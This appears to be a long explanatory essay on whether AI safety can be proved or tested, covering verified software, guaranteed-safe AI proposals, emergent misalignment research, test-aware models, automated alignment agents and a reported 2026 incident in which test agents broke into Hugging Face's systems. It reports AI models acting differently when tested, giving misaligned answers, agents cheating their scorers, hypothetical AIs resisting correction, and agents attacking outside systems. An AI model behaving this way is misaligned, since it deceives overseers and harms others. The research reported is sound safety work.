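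Yang and colleagues found no wrong-code errors in the middle of the CompCert compiler, which its proofs covered, but found many bugs in the same part of the other compilers. Leroy's team then extended the proofs to more of the front end. By early 2011, random testing had found no wrong-code errors in the version under development after about six years of processor time. Random testing cannot show that none exist, but no other compiler in the study did as well.

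Distributed systems are harder programs to get right, because they run on several computers that must agree even when messages go missing or a machine fails. Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues spent more than eight months studying three verified research prototypes, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, for *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017). They read the code and documentation, and ran the systems while duplicating or reordering network messages and causing file system errors.

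"An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems" (2017) reports 16 bugs in three verified systems. Eleven were in the thin layer of unproven code that connects each proven program to the network and the disk, three were in the verification tools, and two were in specifications. None were in the protocols the computers use to reach agreement, which are notoriously hard to program and which the proofs covered.

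Verdi, for example, assumed that a user's request would arrive in one piece. Networks often split requests, which crashed the server. Chapar's proof assumed a reliable network, but its servers communicated by a method that can lose or duplicate messages. The proofs were valid, but their assumptions about the network were false.

The bugs in the tools are more alarming. The program that ran IronFleet's proof checks read the verifier's first message and ignored any later message reporting that the prover had crashed. The verifier's mathematical core was not at fault, but after such a crash the checking program approved anything, including a program that asserted something false.

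IronFleet's specification also did not require the system to carry out each request only once. The original program did so anyway, but Fonseca and colleagues changed seven lines to remove this feature, and the altered program still passed every check. In a banking system, a program like that could process the same payment twice. IronFleet's developers replied that their definition did not include the requirement, and they added a comment to the code to make that clear.

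For comparison, the researchers sampled a year of bug reports from four unverified distributed systems and counted 555 bugs, including 12 in the protocols. They warn against comparing the totals because the unverified systems were mature products with many more features and users. Still, even these well-used products had protocol bugs, while eight months of searching found none in the verified prototypes.

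In these studies, the proofs seem to have eliminated the errors they covered, but they did not guarantee that the software was free of errors. The remaining errors were in assumptions that the developers had not noticed or had not checked, and most came from a few hundred lines of connecting code. A Friendly AI's connection to the world would be far more complicated than a server's connection to its disk.

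### Proposals to do the same for AI

In 2023, physicist Max Tegmark and computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in *Provably Safe Systems* that proof is the only route to controllable advanced AI. They proposed that a powerful AI write both the program and the proof that it meets human requirements, so that people would need to trust only a simple proof checker. People can't read the numbers that make up a neural network as they read code, so Tegmark and Omohundro hoped that other AIs would extract what a network had learned and rewrite it as an ordinary program. They also wanted hardware that would run only programs with the required proof.

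David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues set out a more general framework in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). It has three parts:

- The world model is a mathematical description of how the AI's actions affect the world.
- The safety specification defines which effects are acceptable.
- The verifier produces a certificate, which others can check, that the AI meets the specification if the world model is right.

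For an AI that controls traffic, the world model would describe how quickly cars brake on dry and icy roads and how often drivers ignore a red light. The specification might cap the yearly probability of a collision. The verifier would then have to show that the AI's timetable keeps the probability within this limit. Engineers would have derived this bound on the risk by proof instead of estimating it from trial days.

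The framework grades the world model, the specification and the verifier separately. World models range from none at all, through simulators learned from data, to models that experts have audited or even proved consistent with the laws of physics. Specifications range from a list of test cases to a complete account of what people want, which would have to settle the disagreements over what Friendliness requires. The weakest verifiers provide only test results, while the strongest provide a mathematically sound bound on the probability of harm or an outright proof. "Guaranteed safe" can therefore describe systems with very different levels of assurance, and a strict proof about a crude world model may be worth less than a looser bound on a good one.

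The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public funding body, backed this idea with £59 million through its Safeguarded AI programme, which Dalrymple designed. The programme planned to build a "gatekeeper", an AI workflow that helps experts model a particular field and then checks what other AIs propose to do in it. Its intended uses included managing electricity grids, where engineers already have good models and can write down many of the limits that matter. This aim is much narrower than proving that a general-purpose AI is Friendly, which nobody has done.

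### Machines that write proofs

The labor needed to verify seL4 used to be a strong argument against all such plans. If fewer than 10,000 lines of code take 20 person-years to verify, a program of ten million lines would take 20,000 at the same rate, and probably more, since its parts would interact in more ways.

Language models are reducing the effort verification takes. *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification*, presented at a 2026 conference, describes a system in which a language model suggests proof steps and conventional proof tools repair or finish them. The system proved up to 77.6% of the theorems in a benchmark drawn from seL4. Researchers also recently used AI agents to help verify xv6, a 6,657-line Unix-style kernel, and found 11 bugs in it.

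People had already broken the seL4 verification down into the theorems used in the benchmark, including the invariants that took most of the original effort, so the score doesn't mean that a machine could have verified 77.6% of seL4 by itself. A single missing theorem can also leave the main result unproved. But these systems are improving quickly, and the effort of writing proofs may not remain the main obstacle.

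A proof checker can catch a faulty proof from an AI that people distrust, but no equivalent tool rejects a faulty specification. If machines make proofs easy to produce, people will have to shift their attention to what the theorem states and assumes, where Fonseca and colleagues found most of the problems.

### Proofs about neural networks

A modern AI is mostly a neural network, and people can verify much less about neural networks than about ordinary programs. In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues studied networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Each network had 300 neurons that either pass a signal on or output zero, so there were up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations of these states. Their method ruled out huge numbers of combinations at once. They proved, for instance, that one network always advised a strong right turn when another aircraft was close and approaching from the left.

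Larger networks require rougher methods. If every pixel of a picture may change slightly, a tool can calculate, layer by layer, the highest and lowest values that each neuron could then produce. When the lowest possible score for "cat" is above the highest possible score for anything else, no such change can alter the answer. The limits become looser with each layer, so the tool often cannot prove that a network is reliable even when it is. VGG-16, an image classifier that researchers used as a competition benchmark in 2022, is among the largest networks in this field. It has about 138 million parameters (the adjustable numbers that a network learns), while large language models have hundreds of billions.

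Statistical certificates scale better. In 2019, Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter certified image classifications by adding random noise to every pixel of many copies of an image, classifying each copy and taking a majority vote. If the majority is large enough, no sufficiently small change to the original image can overturn the result. This guarantee has a small, known chance of being wrong, because the sample of copies may be misleading. They certified correct answers for 49% of images in a standard test with 1,000 categories. For the rest, the classifier was wrong or the certificate was not strong enough.

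Tegmark and Omohundro's hope of using what people understand about a network's workings has been tested on a small scale. In 2024, Jason Gross and colleagues proved lower limits on the accuracy of 151 tiny language-model-style networks that picked the largest number from a short list. They found that a better understanding of how a network worked allowed shorter proofs, but that small unexplained errors added up across the network and weakened the result, which is a bad sign for networks billions of times as complex.

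Even a verifier that could handle a network of any size would need a precisely stated property to check. "The aircraft is approaching from the left" and "each pixel changes by at most this much" can be written as conditions on numbers, but nobody knows how to write "the user means to hurt someone" as a condition on the input of a language model.

The Guaranteed Safe AI framework can avoid part of this problem by checking what a network proposes instead of the network itself, as CompCert does for register allocation. A traffic AI might produce timetables by methods nobody understands, while a checker tests each timetable against the world model. For open-ended conversation or a research project, people would first have to work out what the checker should look for.

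### Whether the proof matches the world

Luke Muehlhauser, then the head of MIRI, warned in 2013 that mathematical proofs improve security and safety but do not guarantee them. His main example was an encryption system that Michael Rabin published in 1979. Rabin proved that breaking it was as hard as factoring a very large number, which means finding the primes that multiply to give it. The proof was correct, but an attacker who could get the system to decrypt one message of their choice could often break it completely.

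A toy version with the number 77 shows how. Rabin's system encrypts a message by squaring it and keeping the remainder after division by 77. The attacker picks 10, whose square leaves a remainder of 23, and asks for the decryption of 23. Four numbers have squares that leave this remainder: 10, 32, 45 and 67. If the system returns 45, the attacker subtracts 10 to get 35, which shares the factor 7 with 77. Dividing 77 by 7 gives 11, so the attacker now has both secret factors. Rabin's proof covered only attackers who read encrypted messages, not those who can also request decryptions.

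Muehlhauser did not conclude that designers should give up on proofs, and the record of seL4 and CompCert supports him. A proof removes some kinds of failure, and its writers have to state their assumptions, which others can then check. But the phrase "provably safe" can mislead people who never look at those assumptions.

Andrew Dickson argued in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that proofs are about symbols, while the AI threats that worry people most involve physical things such as viruses, machines and human beings. To prove that a new molecule will not harm anybody, researchers would need an accurate model of the human body and detailed measurements of the bodies in question. They have neither, and Dickson did not expect AI to provide them soon. He also noted that a machine can change in ways that a copied program does not. A proof about a machine no longer applies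 once somebody has tampered with it, so people would have to keep inspecting the machine.

Supporters of guaranteed safety can reply that a model doesn't have to be complete if it is cautious. Klein and colleagues allowed for everything programs might do on seL4 instead of predicting what they would do. Engineers could prove that a bridge stands in any wind up to a certain speed without forecasting the weather. Dickson's objection is therefore weaker where people can put limits on what they don't know, as they often can for a bridge or an electricity grid.

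But the more cautious a model is, meaning the more possibilities it allows for, the less anyone can prove with it. If a model allows the wind to be arbitrarily strong, nobody can prove that the bridge will stand. If a model allows people to react in any way to what an AI tells them, some reactions will be disastrous, and the only provably safe AI will be one that tells them nothing. Friendliness in general includes giving people advice and helping them with new technology, so a cautious model would rule out nearly everything worth doing, while a less cautious one might be wrong.

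Suppose a proof limits the chance of catastrophic harm to one in a million, provided that the world model is right. If the model has a 1% chance of being wrong in some important way, and harm follows one time in ten when it is wrong, the overall chance of harm is about one in a thousand, roughly a thousand times the proven limit.

- If the model is right, the contribution to the risk is at most 0.99 × 0.000001, or about 0.000001.
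- If the model is wrong, the contribution is 0.01 × 0.1, or 0.001.

The total risk is about one in a thousand, which is a thousand times the figure in the proof. Nearly all of it comes from the chance that the model is wrong. A proof that reduced the risk to zero whenever the model was right would therefore barely change the total, but halving the chance of a wrong model would halve it. To get the total down to one in a hundred thousand, the engineers would need to put the chance that the model is wrong at only about one in 11,000.

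The proof is still valuable in this example. If the chance of harm without it was one in ten, the proof has made the AI a hundred times safer, though not as safe as the theorem implies.

Engineers can also prepare for the model to fail by comparing its predictions with events while the AI is running, and switching to a simpler, well-understood controller when the two diverge. If this caught nine out of ten failures before any harm occurred, the total risk would fall to about one in 10,000. It works only if there is some warning, and there might be none, because the first event the model predicts wrongly could be the disaster itself.

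An AI might also make the model's errors more dangerous. When it searches through millions of plans for the one that scores best in the model, it will tend to pick plans that the model overrates, including some whose dangers the model omits, so the one-in-ten figure could be far too low. No theorem about the model can establish that figure or the 1%, so people have to estimate both from evidence about how the model and the AI behave.

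## What experiments on trained models can establish

Developers train a modern AI by adjusting a neural network's parameters until its outputs match chosen examples or earn high scores, rather than by writing goals into its code. No specification describes how the trained AI will behave, so people find out mainly by testing it. A test shows how the AI behaves in one situation. Whether it will behave equally well elsewhere depends on why it behaved well in the test, and several explanations may fit the same results.

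### An AI trained on smiles

In 2001 Hibbard proposed that intelligent machines should have an unconditional love of humans. Simple machines would first learn to recognise happiness in faces, voices and body language. Engineers would then build what these machines learned into a more powerful AI as its values, rewarding it when people were happy. Yudkowsky objected that such an AI might fill the galaxy with tiny molecular smiley faces.

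Hibbard and Yudkowsky argued about this by email in June 2006. Hibbard thought that a superintelligence would recognise human expressions better than people do, so a molecular smiley would not fool it. Yudkowsky answered that the AI could easily tell a smiling person from a molecular smiley but might still count both as examples of what it should produce.

Yudkowsky's 2008 essay *Magical Categories* describes how training data can fit more than one rule. Suppose the data has three smiles marked as good, and some frowns, cats, a boat and a car marked as bad. "Smiling people" fits these labels, and so does "anything shaped like a smile". The two rules would classify a molecular smiley face differently, but nobody had one to label, so the data cannot separate them.

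Many rules can agree with the same set of labels. A four-pixel black-and-white image has 16 possible versions, and there are 2¹⁶, or 65,536, ways to sort them into good and bad. If a teacher labels ten of the versions, the other six can still be sorted in 2⁶, or 64, ways. An image 256 pixels square has 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶ possible versions, so any real set of labels covers almost none of them. The learning method therefore has to favour some rules over others, and it may not favour the one its designers intended.

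Yudkowsky also retells a story, which may not be true, about the US Army training a neural network to spot camouflaged tanks. The researchers trained it on 50 photos with tanks and 50 without, and kept another 100 for testing. The network classified all 100 test photos correctly, but did no better than chance when the Pentagon tried it. The tank photos had been taken on cloudy days and the others on sunny days, so the network had learned to recognise the weather. Testing did not reveal the mistake because the test photos had the same difference in weather.

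Hibbard replied to Yudkowsky that people broadly agree about what is human, and that an AI would learn this consensus if it were rewarded for classifying things as people do. By 2004 he had dropped fixed recognition and proposed an AI that keeps learning what happiness is from human agreement. Yudkowsky thought this only moved the problem, since the AI might mass-produce things that resemble people agreeing.

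Hibbard was right that an intelligent system can learn human categories. A language model trained on human writing can explain why a molecular smiley is not a happy person. But an AI can know what people mean by happiness and still pursue something else. Yudkowsky added that even an AI with a perfect grasp of "smile" could wire people's faces into permanent smiles. A smile is a proxy goal, meaning that it stands in for what people value but only partly matches it.

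While the AI is weak, it can get smiles only by pleasing people, so it behaves well whichever goal it has. In his contribution to Edge's *What Do You Think About Machines That Think?* (2015), Yudkowsky warned that this early success would seem to confirm by experiment that the method works. Hibbard did not claim a guarantee. He doubted that anyone could prove an AI would stay friendly forever, and thought making it "more likely" to be friendly was about the best anyone could do.

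### Reading goals from behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann showed in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017) that even complete knowledge of an agent's behaviour is not enough to determine its goals. They explain behaviour by two hidden parts, a reward function that scores how much the agent wants each result and a planner that turns those wants into actions, including any mistakes and biases.

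Suppose Dana always takes an umbrella when it rains. At least four explanations fit:

- She wants to stay dry and plans sensibly.
- She wants to get wet and always picks the action that serves this goal worst.
- She wants nothing and acts from fixed habit.
- She wants, at each moment, exactly the action she takes, and never looks further ahead.

Each explanation can match what Dana does in every situation. In fact, any reward function fits any behaviour, because the planner might produce that behaviour whatever the reward function is.

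Scientists often handle such problems by preferring the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward function. Any such program must contain enough information to reproduce the behaviour, and the "fixed habit" explanation needs little more. Reversing both Dana's wants and her planning takes two minus signs. A realistic account of her, including her forgetfulness and false beliefs, would be longer than the habit explanation. This part of their argument is only semi-formal, because program lengths depend on the programming language, and someone could design one in which the right answer is the shortest.

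Observers therefore need to assume something about what counts as a mistake. When a chess player leaves her queen undefended, spectators assume that she blundered, not that she wanted to lose. Armstrong and Mindermann call such premises normative assumptions and argue that observation alone cannot supply them. An AI that serves a person without any such assumption can't rule out a large loss by being cautious, because whatever it does, some reward function that fits the evidence makes its loss at least half the largest possible.

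The theorem concerns human preferences, but its mathematics applies to any agent, including a trained AI. Friendliness concerns outward behaviour, so someone who knew everything an AI would ever do could judge whether it was Friendly without knowing its goals. The theorem therefore does not make Friendliness unknowable. It matters more when an AI has to infer people's preferences from their behaviour, or when designers want to predict what an AI will do after it becomes a better planner. An AI with a harmful goal that plans badly may look harmless until its planning improves.

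### What a clean record proves

Nobody can watch everything an AI will do, so testers take a sample. If the AI passes *n* independent tests without a failure, they can say with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below about 3/*n*. The bound from the traffic AI's 3,000 trial days without a crash is one case of this rule. To derive it, suppose the AI fails each test with probability *p*, so that it passes all *n* with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for *p* gives 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), which is very close to 3/*n* because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

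| Tests, all passed | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures this allows in a million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | about 30,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | about 3,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | about 300 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0003% | about 3 |

An AI that passes 10,000 tests without a failure may never fail, but the tests cannot rule out a failure rate of 300 in a million. More tests lower the highest rate that cannot be ruled out, but never to zero. A single failure is enough to refute a claim that the AI is perfect.

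As with the trial days, the bound holds only if the AI is used in conditions like those of the tests. *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026), an unreviewed preprint, examines what happens when an AI's behaviour depends on signs that it is being tested. Its theorem assumes that testers see only a finite set of interactions, that the AI can respond to such signs, and that two possible sets of values lead to the same behaviour in every test but different behaviour elsewhere. No test result can then show which of the two sets the AI has, because both produce every possible record with the same probability.

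The proof is short because the last assumption already contains most of the conclusion. The theorem would not apply if every AI that passed the tests also behaved well elsewhere. Santos-Grueiro presents it as a conditional result and does not claim that testing is useless.

Santos-Grueiro illustrates this with simulated agents that have to cross a grid containing deadly lava. Blue guardrails always surround the bridge in the tests, but are there only half the time in use. One agent always avoids lava. Another avoids it when it detects guardrails and otherwise takes a risky short cut to save steps. He ran each agent 100,000 times in each setting.

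| Agent | Failures in tests | Failures in use |
|---|---|---|
| Always careful | 0.009% | 0.024% |
| Careful near guardrails | 0.008% | 48.381% |

The second agent failed about eight times in 100,000 tests, which puts a 95% upper bound of about 0.014% on its failure rate. Its failure rate in use was more than 3,000 times that bound. The statistics were correct, but they applied only to bridges with guardrails.

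An agent can fail like this without scheming. Santos-Grueiro also describes an agent that relies on guardrails to find its way and gets lost without them. Evaluators cannot tell from test results whether a failure comes from this weakness or from a deliberate policy, although the two might need different remedies.

He also trained a small language model to give one harmless label when told in its instructions that it was being tested and another when told that it was in real use. It gave the right label every time on new questions. When he reworded the instructions without changing their meaning, it gave the intended label in only 15.9% of 2,880 cases and neither label in two-thirds of cases. The experiment establishes that training can produce a model whose behaviour depends on signs of a test. He built the model for that purpose, so the result doesn't indicate how often ordinary training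 has the same effect.

Realistic tests reduce the problem, because an AI that cannot tell a test from real use cannot behave differently in the two. Santos-Grueiro shows that the probability of any behaviour can differ between them by at most √(2*I*), where *I* measures how much the AI's observations reveal about whether it is being tested. If test and real use are equally likely, *I* is zero when the observations reveal nothing and about 0.69 when they reveal the answer with certainty. The bound guarantees a difference below ten percentage points only if *I* is below 0.005, and a difference below one in a million only if *I* is below 5 × 10⁻¹³. Fairly realistic tests might therefore give useful assurance about common failures, but this bound would offer little assurance about rare catastrophes unless the tests were almost perfectly realistic.

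### Narrow training with broad effects

Training can also change behaviour the trainers were not thinking about. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) further trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks. Each answer contained a security flaw and no warning about it. The trained model then wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time, as the researchers expected.

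The fine-tuned GPT-4o gave unexpected answers to questions that had nothing to do with code. It wrote that AI should enslave humans, and suggested that a user who was tired of her husband hire a killer. On a set of questions selected to reveal the problem, 20% of its answers were misaligned, compared with none from the original GPT-4o. The figure for a fine-tuned version of the newer GPT-4.1 was about 50%. Because of how the questions were selected, these rates do not estimate how often the models would give such answers in everyday use.

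Betley and colleagues call the effect emergent misalignment and used control experiments to look for its cause. The effect did not appear after training on secure code, or on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it, for example to teach a class. They suggest that the model learns the apparent intention behind the code as well as the code itself. They also trained models on number sequences written by a model instructed to be evil. These sequences often included numbers such as 666, and the models trained on them also gave misaligned answers, mostly when the questions were formatted like the training data.

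Other researchers have reproduced the effect with different training data. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes models trained on incorrect advice about health, law, personal finance and several other subjects. Every set caused broad misalignment, and subtly wrong advice caused slightly more than obviously wrong advice. This matters for ordinary developers because subtle errors are easier to miss when checking data.

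The effect also varies between models. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reports replicating it on GPT-4o, where the largest increase was 23.1 percentage points on a test of deception. The study also tested open models from four families, with 4 billion to 671 billion parameters. Models that were better aligned before training tended to deteriorate more (a correlation of −0.60).

In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tested whether different learning schedules could keep a model better aligned while it learned the narrow task equally well. They found no strong example of this. However, a model's internal activity before the narrow training helped predict which questions it would answer badly afterwards, so developers may eventually be able to foresee some of the damage.

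Inspecting training data may not reveal that it can make a model misaligned. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, researchers made GPT-4.1 misaligned by training it on insecure code, then had it generate number sequences. They removed every sequence containing a number with sinister associations, such as 666, and trained another model on the rest. The second model could also become misaligned, although a person reading its training data would have seen only ordinary numbers.

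These experiments show that a clean test result applies only to the version of the model that was tested. GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to the chosen questions before the extra training, but gave many afterwards. Developers therefore have to test again after any further training, even if it seems to concern only one narrow skill.

### Remedies that work in the usual tests

Developers can reduce emergent misalignment by mixing good examples with the bad ones, training the model on good examples afterwards, or using "inoculation prompting". This last method adds an instruction to the training examples that makes the bad behaviour seem requested or acceptable. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) tested all three in *Conditional misalignment*. Misaligned answers nearly disappeared from the usual tests, but returned when the questions resembled the training data.

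In one experiment, researchers trained GPT-4o on recipes. All the fish recipes contained a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were safe. When 20% of the recipes were poisonous, the model gave no misaligned answers to the usual questions, one of which begins with the user feeling bored on a road trip. When the researchers changed the road trip to a fishing trip, 8.7% of the answers were misaligned.

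The researchers took 100 answers to each of eight questions. Even 800 clean answers to those questions wouldn't be a random sample of everything people ask, so the 3/*n* rule's upper limit of about 0.4% wouldn't apply to the overall failure rate. One small change of subject led to a rate more than 20 times higher.

They found the same pattern with insecure code:

| Remedy and model | Misaligned answers in the usual test | When the question resembled the training data |
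|---|---|---|
| 20% insecure code mixed with good conversations, GPT-4o | Below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| 20% insecure code mixed with good conversations, GPT-4.1 | Below 2.1% | 31.2% |
| 10,000 good examples after the insecure code, GPT-4o | Near zero | 0.41% |
| Users asked for the insecure code for teaching, GPT-4.1 | Near zero | 7.1% |

The last row revises the result of one of the original control experiments, in which training on code requested for teaching had seemed harmless. The earlier result was correct for the questions the researchers asked, and they found the problem only when they asked different ones. The corresponding rate in GPT-4o was 0.3%, so the finding does not apply equally to every model.

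Inoculation prompting had similar limits. In one test, Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on confident wrong answers to trivia questions, with an instruction to give wrong answers. When they later repeated the instruction but asked about other things, 21.6% of the answers were misaligned. The rate fell to 11.6% when GPT-4.1 had written the training answers itself, which is closer to how companies use the method.

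The remedies still helped a lot. Training on 10,000 good examples left a failure rate of only 0.41%, even on the harder questions. But developers would be wrong to conclude from the usual tests that no failures remained, and they can look for the remaining ones only if they know or guess which features of the training data might trigger them.

### Automated researchers

Human researchers take a long time to find remedies for alignment failures, and AI could speed up the work. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner set AI agents to work on ten known problems, including deception, flattery of the user's opinions, bias, invented facts and compliance with disguised harmful requests.

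The agents ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. For each problem, a team of five read the literature, proposed training methods and tested them on a small open model, sharing results as they went. Each trial lasted about 30 minutes on one processor, and a team could continue for up to 48 hours. The agents could not copy answers from a stronger model or use the test questions as training data. A separate program measured each result and disqualified any method that clearly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

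The program calculated how much of the gap between the original score and a perfect score each method had closed. A model that improves from 60% to 80% has closed half the gap. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of this figure (the nth root of the product of n results) over three to five tests. A method that closes 50%, 50% and 8% of three gaps scores about 27%, compared with an ordinary average of 36%. A method that makes no progress on one test scores zero, so the agents could not succeed by improving only the easiest one.

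The best methods reduced all ten problems. For each problem, the top method also beat the untrained model on a test the agents had never seen. Chen and colleagues then tested the models with Petri, a tool that carries out longer conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour. The trained models did better than the originals for almost every problem and conversation length. The methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

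A method can count as a success and still leave most of a problem unsolved. In two comparisons on flattery, the agents' full set-up closed 23.3% and 29.4% of the gap. These were single runs with small models.

Chen and colleagues also asked 28 researchers with experience in AI safety to propose methods, giving each up to eight hours. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven problems the researchers had tackled, after an average of 6.4 hours. The comparison was uneven because the humans could not revise their ideas after seeing results, and the agents' figure was the best of roughly 150 attempts.

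A clean test is also weaker evidence when the model was chosen as the best of many attempts. Suppose 150 models all have a true failure rate of 1%, and each takes 300 tests. Each model's chance of passing every test is 0.99 to the power of 300, or about 4.9%, so about seven of the 150 will have perfect records by luck. If a developer picks one of the seven and applies the 3/*n* rule, the 95% confidence is not justified, because the model was chosen for its perfect record. To get a valid bound, the developer must test the chosen model again on new questions. Chen and colleagues used an unseen test and Petri conversations for a similar purpose.

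Another experiment was closer to how a company might use such agents. Claude Sonnet 5 chose training data for an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8 that lacked most of its alignment training. In about 60 hours, it found a set of roughly 2,400 examples that raised the early version's score on Petri to 65%. The released version, which had Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72%. Both scores cover only the ten problems in the study.

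The agents sometimes cheated. An AI monitor flagged 39 of 1,601 methods (2.4%). In most of these cases, an agent had resubmitted the same model in the hope of a luckier score. None of the flagged methods was among the final results. The monitor may have missed some cases, and Chen and colleagues warn that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

### From fewer failures to a guarantee

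Chen and colleagues chose problems whose solutions existing tests could score, so they could tell from the score when an agent had proposed a bad method. No such score exists for whether an AI is safe overall, or for a kind of failure nobody has thought of yet.

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that much of alignment research consists of vaguely defined tasks whose results are hard to check. Even AI agents with no wish to sabotage the work could make systematic errors that neither they nor their human supervisors notice. People would then trust a safety case that was wrong. This is an argument about future research programmes, not an experimental finding, but the flawed test photos in the tank story show how a whole set of checks can share one error.

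When a model's behaviour has several possible explanations, evidence from inside the model could help. Santos-Grueiro thinks testers need some evidence of this kind to overcome the limit set by his theorem, and Zhang and colleagues' predictions suggest that a model's internal activity contains useful information. But researchers would still have to show that an internal pattern they associate with good values produces good behaviour in new situations. Nobody has yet done this for Friendliness as a whole.

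Experiments have therefore given evidence of large reductions in particular failures. With enough fresh tests, developers could also justify an upper limit on the failure rate, such as fewer than three failures in 10,000 uses, for one version of a model in conditions like those they tested. The limit would cover only failures that the graders could recognise. No number of successful tests could prove that the model is perfectly Friendly, though one failure would refute it, because that claim covers every situation the model could meet.

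## What a failure of Friendliness is, and the failures seen so far

Yudkowsky's 2001 definitions separate failures of Friendliness that people can correct from those they can't. A failure of Friendliness is a mistake that leads an otherwise Friendly AI to take one or more unfriendly actions. The cause might be an error in its goals or a false belief about the world. The failure is catastrophic if it ends the AI's wish to be Friendly or disables the means of correcting it.

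### Recoverable and catastrophic failures

Neither definition depends on how many people the AI harms. Suppose a traffic AI mistakes a flooded underpass for a dry road and sends a bus into it, killing 40 people. If the AI still has the goal of protecting passengers and its engineers can correct the mistake, the failure is recoverable. Now suppose a faulty update, installed while the roads are empty, makes the AI resist all further correction. This failure is catastrophic even though nobody has been hurt yet, because people can no longer fix anything else the AI gets wrong.

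"Recoverable" therefore describes the AI and not the damage, since correcting the AI does not bring back the 40 passengers. Even an AI that killed everyone through an honest mistake, such as releasing a virus it believed harmless, might still want to be Friendly. Whether its failure was catastrophic in the 2001 sense would depend on whether the AI could be corrected without the people it had killed.

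Yudkowsky asked for zero nonrecoverable errors, which is a much weaker demand than zero errors. He told designers to assume that nobody can switch off the first version of an AI if it goes wrong, although futurists often assume that someone can. The first AI to grow beyond human intelligence therefore has to get there without making an error that nobody can undo. He still called every mistake unacceptable, however small, although he expected designers to make some. One nonrecoverable error could affect everything the AI does afterwards, while even a thousand recoverable errors might just mean a lot of repair work.

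A recoverable error can also become catastrophic if engineers notice a wrong goal only after the AI has learned to rewrite itself and resist them. Yudkowsky suggested a precaution called "controlled ascent", in which a young AI saves its state and stops if its self-improvement suddenly speeds up, then waits for its programmers to catch up.

### Wrong targets and wrong workings

In a 2008 essay on AI and global risk, Yudkowsky divided failures by their cause. In a philosophical failure, the makers choose the wrong target, so the AI would do no good even if it worked as planned. In a technical failure, the AI does not work the way its makers believe. He called these categories informal, and one project can fail in both ways.

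Either kind of failure can be recoverable or catastrophic, as the traffic AI illustrates:

| | Engineers can still correct the AI | Engineers can no longer correct the AI |
|---|---|---|
| **Philosophical failure** | The makers ask only for fewer crashes. The AI holds most traffic at red, and ambulances arrive late. The makers add travel time to its goals. | The makers ask only for fewer crashes and tell the AI to resist any change that would cause more. It blocks the new goal, because faster traffic means some extra crashes. |
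| **Technical failure** | The makers ask for a sensible balance of safety and speed, but the AI fails to detect cyclists in heavy rain. The makers find the fault in accident reports and repair it. | The makers ask for the same balance, but a bug makes the AI treat all their messages as forgeries. It keeps missing cyclists and rejects the repair. |

The right-hand column assumes that the engineers cannot switch off or replace the AI either. If they could, both failures would still be recoverable.

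The two causes need different remedies. If engineers could prove that the AI meets its specification, and the specification covered cyclists and messages from the makers, the proof would prevent both technical failures. It wouldn't prevent the two philosophical failures, because in those the AI does what its makers specified.

### Following the letter of a request

In many stories about AI, a machine does what somebody said instead of what they meant. Yudkowsky calls this the Devil's Contract problem, after folk tales such as the one in which a man wishes for renewed youth and turns into a baby. In the "diabolic" version, the servant understands the wish and twists it out of resentment, while in the "golemic" version it does not understand, like a golem (a clay figure brought to life) that keeps digging until its ditch is ten miles long. Sceptics tell a similar story about an AI that is asked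 to solve the Riemann Hypothesis, an open problem in mathematics, and turns the solar system into computing equipment, killing everyone.

In 2001 Yudkowsky thought people raised this scenario "far too often given its relative severity and probability". He considered most versions anthropomorphic, and the diabolic version plainly gives the AI a human grudge. His design was meant to deal with the golemic version by having the AI treat a programmer's words as evidence of what she intends.

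Richard Loosemore, an AI researcher, criticized the golemic version in 2012. In a common example, an AI told to make people happy puts everyone on a drip of dopamine, a brain chemical associated with pleasure. Loosemore objected that a superintelligence would know nobody meant this. A machine that misread such a simple request would misread much else too, he argued, so it would hardly be clever enough to overpower humanity.

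Bensinger replied in 2013 that knowing what people mean is different from caring about it. A superintelligence might understand a request better than the person who made it, but it would still act on the goals its makers gave it when it was less intelligent. If those goals amounted to "maximise dopamine", its later insight into human happiness would not change them. Telling the AI to do what people mean does not avoid the difficulty, because its makers must first build an AI whose goal is to follow that instruction.

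Loosemore's argument works against the idea of an AI that is brilliant at everything except understanding requests. It does not show that an AI that understands requests would use that understanding to choose its goals. Bensinger is right that intelligence alone does not create this connection, but designers could try to build it, as Yudkowsky did by making the AI treat its goals as guesses about what is Friendly.

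### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), most of the activity came from a research model that the company never intended to release. A public model, GPT-5.6 Sol, also took part.

The agents were taking a test called ExploitGym, in which each agent must use a particular security flaw in a program to obtain a secret code. OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability. Before the incident, none of its models had solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and some tasks may have no solution. During the incident, 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another came from those 198.

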